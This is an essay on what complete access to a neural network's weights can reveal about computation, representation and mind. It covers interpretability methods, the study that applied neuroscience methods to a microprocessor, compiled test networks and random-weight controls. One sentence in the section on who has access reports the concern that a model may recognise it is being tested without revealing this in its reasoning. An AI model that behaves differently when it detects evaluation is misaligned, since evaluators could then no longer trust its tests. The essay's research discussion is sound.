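# What complete access to a neural network can settle about minds

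## The argument that full access makes networks good test systems

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through long sequences of simple arithmetic, using numbers adjusted by an automatic training process. The language models behind chatbots are very large neural networks. Anyone who has a full copy of such a program can read every number in it, duplicate it exactly, and change any part to see what happens, which nobody can do with a brain. Some philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers conclude that networks are unusually good for testing theories about minds, specifically theories of what it takes for a physical thing to follow an algorithm, represent its surroundings, hold beliefs or have experiences. The main doubt is that several incompatible interpretations might fit all the physical facts equally well, which philosophers call underdetermination.

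### What a trained network is, and what researchers can do to it

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), a standard textbook, describes neural networks as built from units. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For example, with inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a bias of 0.5, the total is 0.87, so the activation under ReLU is also 0.87. In the simplest networks, units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. After training, the weights stay the same while the activations change with the input.

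A large network's weights come from training rather than being chosen by hand. A procedure called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the network's errors, and the program then shifts every weight slightly to reduce them, repeating this many times. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, repeats a colleague's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". An engineer who inspects one finds matrices containing billions of numbers, with no labels explaining what any of them do.

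Full access to a network means being able to read every weight and activation, run the network on any input, and change any part of it. The simplest way to use this access is to record activations and look for patterns. Probing is more systematic. Researchers train a second, small model (a probe) to predict some property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural, from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but that would be no reason to think that the pond represents the word.

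To find out which parts of a network contribute to its behavior, researchers have to intervene. In an ablation, they remove a part or set it to a neutral value and see what changes. This is similar to studying brain lesions and has a similar weakness. Networks tend to spread information over many units and use each unit for several purposes, so the effects of the damage can be hard to interpret.

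An interchange intervention replaces the value of one internal component with the value it had on a different input. In Millière and Buckner's example, a language model completes a sentence about the capital of France with "Paris", and the researcher stores the activations. The same sentence about Germany gives "Berlin". The researcher then repeats the Germany run with one component set to its value from the France run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer. This method is more delicate than an ablation because it uses a value that the component really takes on some input, so it can test a specific guess about what that value stands for.

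### Olah's comparison with neuroscience

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay by Chris Olah, lists six advantages that studying neural networks has over neuroscience. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, studies the insides of networks and says he knows little about neuroscience, so the list is best read as a practitioner's account of why his work is easier.

The first advantage Olah gives is that researchers can record how every unit in a network responds to millions of images, without noise or fatigue, and return to the same units later. Neuroscientists can reach only some neurons and present a limited number of stimuli. The second is that researchers can read all of a network's connections, including how strong each one is and whether it excites or inhibits. Neuroscientists are still working towards the connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, and Olah points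 out that even a finished map would leave out those two properties. The third is that image-recognition networks reuse the same weights at every position in a picture, so there are fewer distinct neurons to study. He estimates that the early visual layers of InceptionV1, a much-studied network of this type, have about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with some 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex.

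The next two advantages concern cause and effect. Starting from random noise, researchers can adjust an image step by step until it strongly activates a chosen unit. If a whole dog's head emerges, the unit responds to dogs' heads; if only an eye appears, it probably responds mainly to eyes. Researchers can also edit the network itself. Olah cites two examples: Bau and colleagues removed trees and windows from generated pictures by ablating units, and Hilton and colleagues blinded an artificial agent to one particular enemy while preserving its other skills. The sixth advantage is exact copying. Every laboratory can examine the same InceptionV1, in which the unit labelled 4c:447 detects cars, whereas a neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it and can never give it to a colleague.

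Another advantage for Olah is that he does not have to weigh animal suffering against the value of his results. This advantage is harder to claim when networks are used to test theories of consciousness, because if a network did have experiences, copying and ablating it would raise moral questions too. Olah briefly acknowledges that people should think about when networks might deserve moral consideration.

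Most of the listed advantages apply to any network whose weights researchers have. The third has weakened most, since a large language model has billions of distinct weights even though it reuses them at each position in a text. In 2026 Olah made a similar case to computational neuroscientists at Cosyne, their largest conference. ccli (2026), who was in the audience, agreed in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* that language models are easier to study than brains, because researchers can freeze them, reset them and run far more tests than on any mouse, but reported that the talk was poorly received. Many of those who remain in neuroscience want to understand animals and brains in particular, and studying a more convenient system does not answer their question.

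### The argument step by step

Convenience alone does not make something a good test of a theory. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from a thought experiment that gets closer to the point. Suppose scientists could record a brain's activity in any detail they liked, during any task, and could alter that activity with unlimited precision. How much work would remain before they could explain thought? A great deal, according to a long line of philosophers and cognitive scientists, because explanations of thought usually describe computations over representations, and a recording of neural activity does not come labelled with either. With artificial networks, researchers are often already in the imagined position. Spelled out, the argument runs:

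1. Theories of computation, representation, belief or consciousness give conditions under which a physical system has these things.
2. To apply such a theory to a system, one needs the physical facts that the conditions mention, including facts about what the system would do if some part of it changed.
3. In brains most of these facts are out of reach, so when a theory gives no clear verdict, its defenders can blame missing data.
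4. In artificial networks the facts are available, and the only limit is how much computation it takes to extract them.
5. Some networks do the kinds of things that the theories were meant to explain.
6. So networks are a better place than brains to find out whether a theory gives definite verdicts, and whether those verdicts help to predict anything.

Geiger and colleagues assert step 4 outright and call networks a "unique test bed" for ideas about computation and explanation. They have a good example for step 5, a test of abstract thought in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within one pair (same or different) is also the relation within the other. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at this test, pigeons have not, and some theorists thought it required a symbolic architecture that neural networks lack. But networks with ordinary training can also do it,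 including with objects that are new to them.

The limit in step 4 is severe. A network with only 300 units has 2<sup>300</sup> sets of units that one could ablate, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A researcher can look up any single fact but never all of them, and so has to decide where to look. Having the numbers is also far from understanding them. Millière and Buckner point out that one could write out a whole language model as a single mathematical function and still be unable to explain its behaviour in a particular case. I don't think either point defeats the argument.

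 The argument's promise is diagnostic: when the interpretation of a network stays in doubt, nobody can put the doubt down to a missing electrode.

A bigger problem is that a test needs an independently known answer. We can test a thermometer in boiling water because we know the boiling point independently. For most trained networks, there is no independent answer to what a given unit represents, so full access can show that a theory is vague or predicts badly, but not that its verdicts are true. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) makes a narrower proposal. She argues that neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard tools for analysing neural activity work, and should try them on artificial networks, much as two researchers had earlier tried such tools on a microprocessor. Conclusions about human minds need a further premise,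 such as the claim, in notes to an interview with Olah by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that evolution and network training often arrive at similar solutions to similar problems.

### Who has this access in practice

Full access to a closed model, which customers can use only through the developer's servers, belongs to the developer, while anyone with enough computing power can have full access to an open-weight model by downloading its weights. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) listed DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI as publishing the weights of their most advanced models, while Google DeepMind and xAI had published only the weights of less advanced models. Anthropic had given one outside safety researcher the same access as an employee. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for developers and others, argues that outside evaluators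 now need to see inside closed models, because a model may recognise that it is being tested without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

Weights also don't include the history of how they were produced. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI* argues that researchers also need the training data, the code and the checkpoints (copies saved during training), all of which Ai2 publishes for its Olmo models. Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* likewise distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones. Some philosophers hold that what a state represents depends partly on how the system came to have it. If they are right, the weights alone are incomplete evidence of what a network's states represent.

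### Five questions that access might settle

People who disagree about whether access can reveal a mind may have different questions in view:

1. Which function does the network compute, that is, which output goes with which input?
2. By which algorithm does it compute that function?
3. What do its inner states represent?
4. Does it believe anything, or plan?
5. Does it experience anything?

The vision scientist David Marr provided the usual vocabulary for the first two. He held that an information-processing device needs explaining at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the device computes and why. The cash register adds, because addition fits our rules for combining prices, such as the rule that the order of the goods doesn't affect the bill. The middle level is how it adds, which means a way of representing numbers (say, decimal digits)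 and an algorithm (add from the right and carry). The bottom level is the physical machinery. The levels constrain each other only loosely. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the cash register, and another machine may get the same totals by a different one.

In a network, the weights and the arithmetic done with them serve as the bottom level, and full access gives researchers that whole level. They can also check the function on any input they choose, though a language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. They still have to infer the algorithm.

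Representation requires more. Millière and Buckner, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, say that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can misrepresent the thing. The last condition depends on a standard of correctness, which is not among the numbers in the network's file. Belief and planning require representations that play particular roles in guiding what a system does. Theories of consciousness disagree about which facts are relevant to experience, so a complete list of facts would not by itself settle which theory is right.

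### A small network with two readings

Even the question about algorithms can be awkward in a network that fits on one line. Take two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, each 0 or 1, and let

h<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)

h<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1)

y = h<sub>1</sub> − 2h<sub>2</sub>

The output y is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and otherwise 0. This function is called exclusive or (XOR). Jurafsky and Martin use nearly the same network to show what a middle layer adds, since a single perceptron, an early type of unit, cannot compute XOR.

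On a logical reading, h<sub>1</sub> stands for "at least one input is 1" (OR), h<sub>2</sub> stands for "both are" (AND), and the network computes "OR and not AND". On an arithmetical reading, the network adds two binary digits: h<sub>1</sub> is their sum, h<sub>2</sub> is the carry, and the sum minus twice the carry is the digit to write down. Both readings give the right output for all four inputs. They differ on the input (1,1), where h<sub>1</sub> is 2, because on the logical reading this 2 means the same as a 1.

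An interchange intervention can exploit that. If we run the network on (1,0) but give h<sub>1</sub> the value it has on (1,1), the logical reading predicts that y will stay at 1, because OR is true of both inputs. The arithmetical reading predicts 2 − 0 = 2, which is what the network outputs. The table covers every combination of values that such swaps can produce. Its last column counts any y above 0 as 1 and everything else as 0.

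| h<sub>1</sub> | h<sub>2</sub> | Where it occurs | Logical prediction | Arithmetical prediction | Actual y | y as a bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | input (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | inputs (0,1) and (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | input (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | only after a swap | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | only after a swap | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | only after a swap | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

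The logical reading fails in three of the six rows if y is treated as a number, but it is right in all six if y is treated as a bit. In the second case, no interchange intervention can distinguish the two readings. Nothing inside the network determines whether y is a number or a bit, but a larger system containing the network might, for instance if the next component responded only to whether y was above 0. Geiger and colleagues also sort a numerical output into two classes in their hand-built example, and their own theory of what it is to implement an algorithm relies on such translations.

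The same network shows that a successful probe proves little, because the information it reads may have no effect on the output. A probe could read AND perfectly from h<sub>1</sub> alone, because h<sub>1</sub> is 2 exactly when both inputs are 1. Yet if y is taken as a bit, changing h<sub>1</sub> from 1 to 2 never alters the output, whatever h<sub>2</sub> is.

The problem is worse for h<sub>2</sub>, because "both inputs are 1" and "there is a 1 to carry" are true of exactly the same inputs. No swap or ablation in this network could favour one description over the other. If a larger machine added h<sub>2</sub> into the next column of a sum, there would be a good reason to call it a carry. But someone with full access to only these three lines of arithmetic would not find that reason, because it depends on what surrounds the network.

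## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

An old computer processor is a good place to test methods of analysis because researchers can have full access to it and check their findings against its documented design. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied seven standard neuroscience methods to such a processor. The methods produced a lot of data that looked like brain recordings, along with some correct findings and some false ones, but none of it came close to explaining how the chip works.

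### From a broken radio to a games console

The idea of testing a method on a solved problem had reached biology some years earlier. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, took it from his high school mathematics teacher. Lazebnik, who studied how cells die, imagined biologists trying to repair his old transistor radio, which had about a hundred components. They would buy many identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone would find a wire whose loss stops the music, and then a long metal object at the end of it, which they would name the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory would find a graphite object that seemed to do the same job in other radios. The quarrel would last until a third researcher found the switch that decides which of the two matters. (The objects are presumably the antennas for two wavebands.)

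Lazebnik granted that biologists could sometimes repair the radio this way, for instance if a part had visibly burnt out. But if several parts were out of tune, they would look normal and have normal connections, so the biologists would not be able to repair the radio. He thought biology lacked the formal, quantitative language that engineers use to describe circuits.

Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, told a similar story about researchers who study a computer with electrodes, heat cameras and hammer blows. Lazebnik and Brown imagined their results, whereas Jonas and Kording ran the experiments. Jonas explains on his project page, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, that they wanted to get around a deadlock in which neuroscientists cannot test their methods without large datasets, but cannot tell whether the datasets will be useful until they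 have tested the methods.

The microprocessor in the study was the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that powered the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes, and traced how its 3,510 transistors connect. A transistor is an electrical switch, and engineers know exactly how it responds to its inputs, so the wiring diagram was enough to simulate the whole chip, down to the voltage on every wire. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second and is accurate enough to run commercial games.

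Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each game (more than 250 screen images) with nobody playing.

### What an explanation of a processor looks like

A processor repeatedly reads an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. Those parts then carry out the instruction, for example by adding the numbers in two registers, which are small stores that hold one byte each. The arithmetic unit adds with one-bit adders, each of which turns two bits into a sum and a carry. An adder is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

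Jonas and Kording hoped to recover this kind of explanation because it connects the levels, so that someone can start from a transistor and work up to the operation it helps perform. The explanation covers any program the chip might run, so Donkey Kong isn't part of it.

### The seven methods

The first analysis used only the wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording had earlier developed a program that sorts neurons into types by their connections, and they applied it to the part of the chip that contains three of the registers. The resulting groups were transistors that hold a stored value, transistors that mostly turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse, and transistors that control the registers' access to a shared data line. These groups correspond to different roles in the design, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Researchers who found such groups in a brain would take them for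 types of cell. The results also gave no hint of what the circuit computes.

Jonas and Kording then lesioned the chip by forcing each transistor in turn to stay permanently on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first image of each game. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for just one. (These counts add up to 3,511, but the chip has 3,510 transistors, so one of the counts must be slightly off.) The 186 belong to adders and other simple circuits that any program can use, though a neuroscientist might report one of them as a "Donkey Kong transistor". Presumably a game still reached its first image when the code for that image didn't need the damaged circuit. Jonas and Kording expected that the pattern would not carry over to other games.

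To plot tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike", like the electrical pulse of a neuron, and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors spiked much more often at certain brightness levels, producing curves much like those in papers on the visual system. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of the five transistors they display is directly involved in setting brightness. They suspected that the curves arose because both the chip's activity and the picture's brightness change between stages of the game.

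Jonas and Kording also looked for coordination among 64 transistors while the chip ran Space Invaders. Almost every pair had a weak correlation or none, but a model that assumed the transistors were independent was badly wrong about how often many of them would switch together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation in neural tissue, and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. Transistors produce very similar statistics even though they interact in a much simpler way.

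The fifth method imitated electrodes and brain scanners, which pick up the average activity of a region. On the chip, these averages had rhythms that differed between regions. Their power fell as frequency rose, in roughly the way that some neuroscientists read as a sign that the brain organises itself near a critical point between order and disorder. Nobody designed the chip to produce this pattern. The rhythms are by-products of the computation, and we can learn little from their frequencies about how information moves through the chip.

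Jonas and Kording then tested the regional averages for Granger causality. One signal "Granger-causes" another if adding its past to the other's own past improves predictions of the other. The test correctly showed that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts about recent results, and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register where sums end up. But it falsely indicated that the two parts of the decoder communicate during Donkey Kong, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall. A researcher without the chip's design could not have told which results were correct.

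The last method was the only one to use all 3,510 transistors at once. A standard algorithm compressed their activity during Space Invaders into six components, and Jonas and Kording compared each component with 25 signals whose purpose was known. Two components followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that indicates whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it. These matches are real and the signals matter to the chip, but the matches don't show what happens to an instruction after the chip has read it. The researchers also had help that no neuroscientist has, because they chose the number of components that gave the most interpretable result and had a list of named signals to compare them with.

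### Access without a hypothesis

Jonas and Kording accepted that neuroscientists could understand a processor, but doubted that they would do so with "the approaches they are currently taking". Access to the chip was still very useful, since photographs of the silicon led to a complete wiring diagram and then to an exact simulation. Jonas and Kording call the diagram a crucial first step.

However, engineers' understanding of the chip is weak evidence that access is enough to understand a system, because engineers designed the chip. Even the Visual6502 group already knew a lot, including what a transistor looks like on silicon and how it behaves. The study lacked a way to work out the architecture from the transistors without already knowing it.

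Jonas and Kording say it would have helped most to know that processors contain adders, because they could then have searched for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise concludes that the study lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, the main published response to the study, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues give a biological example. A barn owl finds its prey in the dark partly by using the tiny difference in when a sound reaches each ear. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm for this, in which nerve fibres delay the signals by different amounts and cells respond when two signals coincide. Researchers later looked for these parts in owls and largely found them. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that any amount of recording would have produced the explanation if nobody had already thought of the algorithm. In a later interview,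 The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 339*, Krakauer compares a complete wiring diagram to a library, which is valuable to someone who arrives with a question.

Jonas and Kording found partial or mistaken descriptions of a chip that already has an agreed explanation, and more use of the same access would expose the mistakes. For example, anyone who suspects that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong can trace its wires to an adder and run a fourth game. The chip study is therefore not a case of underdetermination, in which incompatible explanations fit all the facts. By contrast, both readings of the XOR network survived every possible swap when the output counted as a single bit.

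### How fair was the test?

Neuroscientists were divided over the study before it was formally published. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas recalls presenting it at an MIT workshop. Some listeners said they had thought of the same idea ten years earlier, he recalls, and others accused him of attacking a straw man.

Krakauer and colleagues object that ten seconds of a game with no player hardly counts as behaviour. Jonas and Kording had conceded part of this, since their simulation was too slow for anyone to play and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for the controls. But Krakauer and colleagues think that a full recording of a real game would have been no better without a hypothesis. In their view, an engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the game, including the movements on the screen, the scoring and the effects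 of the joystick, and then ask how the chip meets the game's requirements. This is a good way to find out how Space Invaders works, but less obviously a way to discover the processor's architecture, which is the same for every game.

A related complaint is that no task isolated a single operation. Jonas and Kording agree, writing that the lesions would have been far more informative if the chip had done the same sum over and over. They left such custom programs for later because experimenters can't make a brain do just one thing. That reason doesn't apply to artificial networks, because researchers can choose any input.

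Six of the seven methods also involved no intervention, and the lesions were crude, since they only jammed a switch and gave a yes-or-no result. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster points out that the study left out direct stimulation. He suggests driving a single transistor first to learn how it responds, then a handful to identify the logic gates, then whole circuits such as adders. Combined with the wiring diagram, the results could reveal the hierarchy that engineers recognise. This is plausible for a chip, though he does not carry it out. It also depends on knowing where each circuit begins and ends, and he admits that nobody knows whether the brain divides up this way.

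The most serious objection is that a processor's software is separate from its hardware, while in the brain "the software is the hardware", as Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, told Science News. The rules of Donkey Kong are in a game cartridge, and the processor follows the instructions it reads from there, so correlations between transistors and the game were unlikely to reveal much. A trained network is closer to the brain in this respect because its weights store what it has learned, although the text a user gives a language model can work rather like a separate program.

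Sejnowski also argued that evolution shaped the brain while a small team designed the chip, so there is no reason to expect the same methods to suit both. Jonas and Kording agree that one should be careful about generalising, but reply that brains, too, have many modules and prominent rhythms, and that most of the differences should make the chip easier to study because it is small, has one type of part, and always does the same thing in the same conditions. That answers the concern about size, but a simple system can still be organised in a way that a given method cannot detect. In *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist explains why the chip might be an unusually bad case. Engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer independent, so that the same chip can run any program and the same program can run on different machines. Learning instead adjusts the parts of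 a brain or a network little by little according to how well the whole performs, which ties their activity to the task. This would explain why researchers have found many interpretable units in trained networks with much the same methods that failed on the chip. The neuroscientist offers this explanation as a guess, and it needs a more direct test, but it fits the facts better than the view that the methods are worthless everywhere.

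### A second attempt on the same chip

Kording later returned to the chip to study a narrower question, whether a method can work out from recordings alone which transistors affect which. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) first established the right answers by disturbing each transistor with a distinct pattern of activity, at 320 moments in the run, and recording which others changed within half a clock tick. Real effects were rare, and in one stretch of Donkey Kong only about 300 of 36,000 pairs of transistors had a causal link.

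Wang and Kording then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to recognise causal pairs from the transistors' undisturbed activity. They trained it on half of the chip's transistors during Donkey Kong and tested it on the other half, including during the two games it had not seen. The table gives each method's average precision, which is 1 if the method ranks every causal pair above all the non-causal pairs. Random guessing would score around 0.01 because so few pairs are causal.

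| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The old methods do much better than chance, but most of the links near the top of their lists would be false. The transformer is about four times as good, which supports the idea that a method can succeed if it suits the system. However, it needed thousands of correct answers from interventions for training, and neuroscientists mostly lack such answers. Researchers with full access to a network can get them, but they can also directly measure the effects they care about. Even a perfect list of which transistors affect which would not show that some of them form an adder.

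Disturbing transistor 452, which is linked to the clock, changed many other transistors at one moment but very few at two earlier ones. Transistor 134 affected nothing at the moment shown, although wires connect it to other parts. A single lesion or a wiring diagram can therefore mislead about what a part does over time.

Jonas and Kording wanted the chip to become a test case, and *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists it among the datasets for evaluating methods that infer causes from recordings.

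### Which failures carry over to networks

Some of the trouble came from methods that researchers with full access don't need. Neuroscientists average over regions because they can't record every neuron, and use Granger causality because they often can't intervene. Researchers studying an artificial network can read each unit separately, and the program specifies the order in which the layers compute.

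Other failures do carry over. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare neuroscience with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside networks, and find the same faulty inferences in both. The transistors that seemed to respond selectively to a certain brightness have counterparts in image-recognition networks, where a unit's selectivity for some kind of picture is often a poor guide to how much the network needs that unit. Some clearly selective units do matter when researchers manipulate them, so selectivity is a reasonable place to start looking. Probes carry a similar risk, because language models encode grammatical properties that their training task doesn't require.

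A popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, describes a network's activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time. This compression raises a further problem because, as Hu and colleagues note, the description is not unique. A researcher who picks the most readable version is in much the same position as Jonas and Kording when they chose six components.

Ablation is the closest parallel to the chip's lesions, but in one respect its results are harder to interpret. When researchers remove an attention head (a component of a language model that moves information between words), later components can partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input. A small effect may therefore mean either that the head was unimportant or that other components compensated for its loss. Hu and colleagues find the same problem in zebra finches. Silencing one brain region stops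 a bird's song at once, but the song soon recovers after permanent damage to that region.

Even a large effect shows only that a part matters, not what it does. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers name the operation they think a part performs, then predict which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. For example, someone who thinks a transistor in the 6502 helps carry a 1 from the third binary digit to the fourth can predict that damaging it will cause errors in sums that depend on that carry and leave the rest correct, whichever game is running.

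## Networks whose workings are known in advance, and networks with nothing to find

Jonas and Kording could separate true findings from false ones because they had the processor's design. But a processor isn't a trained network, so their results are only indirect evidence about methods for analysing networks. Researchers have since tested these methods on networks for which they also know the right answer in advance. In a positive control, they analyse a network whose mechanism they already know and check whether the method finds it. In a negative control, they analyse a network that has never learned anything, so any learned mechanism the method reports must be spurious.

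### Building a network around a known mechanism

Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, makes a transformer without any training. A researcher writes a short program in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to operations a transformer can perform, and Tracr translates the program into weights. For example, a program might report, at each letter of a text, what share of the letters so far are x. Tracr sets the weights of one layer to mark every x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. It then sets up an attention head in the next layer that attends equally to all the letters so far and averages their marks. The researcher therefore knows what each part of the network does and which parts do nothing.

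Compiled networks, however, look very different from trained ones. InterpBench, a collection of test networks by Gupta and colleagues, reduces the difference by training a transformer to contain the compiled circuit. During training, an interchange intervention on a part of the circuit has to change the output as the program predicts, while one on any other part should leave the output unchanged. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the resulting weights and activations are close to those of naturally trained transformers. That paper adds descriptions of what 163 components do in 84 such circuits, as a test for AI agents. The agents are told where the circuit is and have to work out the role of each component, whereas an analyst of an unfamiliar network would also have to find the circuit. The test uses many different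 programs partly because an agent might otherwise repeat what it has read about a famous circuit.

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported a new source of test networks in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, they found, could write the weights of small game-playing networks directly, without training. A team at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment within days. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) then used one of Astra's networks, which plays the bat-and-ball game Breakout, as a positive control. They asked two language models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to translate the network back into ordinary program code. Both models could do calculations on the weights but were told not to run the network or simulate the game.

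Both models wrote programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tried. The programs also matched the design Astra described when it wrote the network, in which one pair of units detects the ball's direction, four others compute where it will come down, and the next layer moves the paddle to that spot. Neither model found any connection to the bricks, which the network does not use. The two models also decompiled three weaker Breakout networks written by other models, and their programs reproduced those networks' flaws.

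This recovery is about as good as possible, but the network was easy to analyze. Only 4% of its weights are nonzero, and their median size is 10, so its units behave like on/off switches. A network trained on the game in the usual way uses nearly all its weights, and their median size is 0.08. Goworek and colleagues suggest that written networks could make test cases more varied, but add that someone would still have to show that they are relevant to trained ones.

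### Lindsay's case for test systems without an answer key

Written networks also work best for tasks that a person could program. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task for which no short program is known. Its three attempts averaged 50% accuracy, while a trained network of the same shape reached 97%. Simply comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82%. So when researchers can specify a network's mechanism in advance, the task is usually one that hardly needs a neural network.

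Lindsay raised a general form of this problem in 2022. Neuroscientists who tune their methods on clean, hand-picked examples may end up with methods that find only the simple mechanisms they already expect. Knowing the answer can also steer an analyst towards it, and the analyst then credits the method. Lindsay therefore counts it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Revealing a mechanism nobody had thought of is a harder test of a method than confirming a known design.

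When a network's workings aren't known in advance, a method has to be checked by further experiments. A researcher applies the method, turns the result into a hypothesis about how the network works, and intervenes on the network to see if the hypothesis predicts what happens. Lindsay doesn't require the network to work like a brain. A useful method should apply to two species that solve a task differently and reveal the difference. It should do the same for an animal and a network, provided the network's data meet the method's assumptions.

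She gives an example of a tool that such tests call into question. Neuroscientists often compare two neural systems by checking which pairs of stimuli produce similar patterns of activity in each. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that, in networks trained on the same tasks, these comparisons partly reflect features unrelated to the networks' function. Analyzing how activity changes over time gave more consistent results.

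Under Lindsay's procedure, two rival hypotheses can pass every experiment, as both readings of the XOR network did when the output counted as a single bit. Positive controls such as compiled networks don't share this weakness, because the researcher knows which program went in. It seems sensible to use both kinds of test, since a method that can't find a planted mechanism is unlikely to be reliable on an unknown one.

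### Methods that find something in random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and supposedly asked it to judge their emotions. Functional MRI uses blood oxygen to estimate brain activity in each of thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. In a standard analysis of the time, activity in some of the salmon's voxels appeared to predict what the photographs showed.

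The mistake was not allowing for the number of tests. If each voxel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing by luck, about ten out of 10,000 will pass even in a brain that is doing nothing. Standard statistical corrections set a stricter threshold when there are more tests.

The 2025 paper demonstrates something similar with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. Several patterns passed the usual threshold for significance. A simple probe could also predict the sentiment with some success, although the randomized network had learned nothing about films or language.

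A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations, but not the probe's result. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can itself learn which activations go with "dreadful". The activations therefore do contain information about sentiment, but concluding that the network works out the sentiment would be a false discovery.

Other methods have the same problem. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer, but Adebayo and colleagues (2018) showed that some of these maps still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised. Heap and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking for what the texts that activate it have in common, such as legal language or city names. They found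 apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights too, and an automated test of interpretability scored these features about as highly as those from trained transformers. This is presumably partly because text is full of recurring patterns, which survive being passed through random weights. If so, a feature that responds to city names is evidence about the text but may not be evidence about what the network has learned.

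Interventions don't automatically solve the problem. Researchers have also found circuits in small random networks, and have used flexible enough alignment maps to match random language models to algorithms.

Researchers can correct for this by running the whole analysis on both the trained network and a copy with random weights, and counting only the difference. In the 2025 paper, this comparison eliminates some probe findings and makes many others much weaker. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers to see whether the finding depends on that block, or use a checkpoint from early in training to see whether the finding was there before the network could do the task. Neuroscientists have no equivalent, since nobody can produce a copy of a brain with its learning removed.

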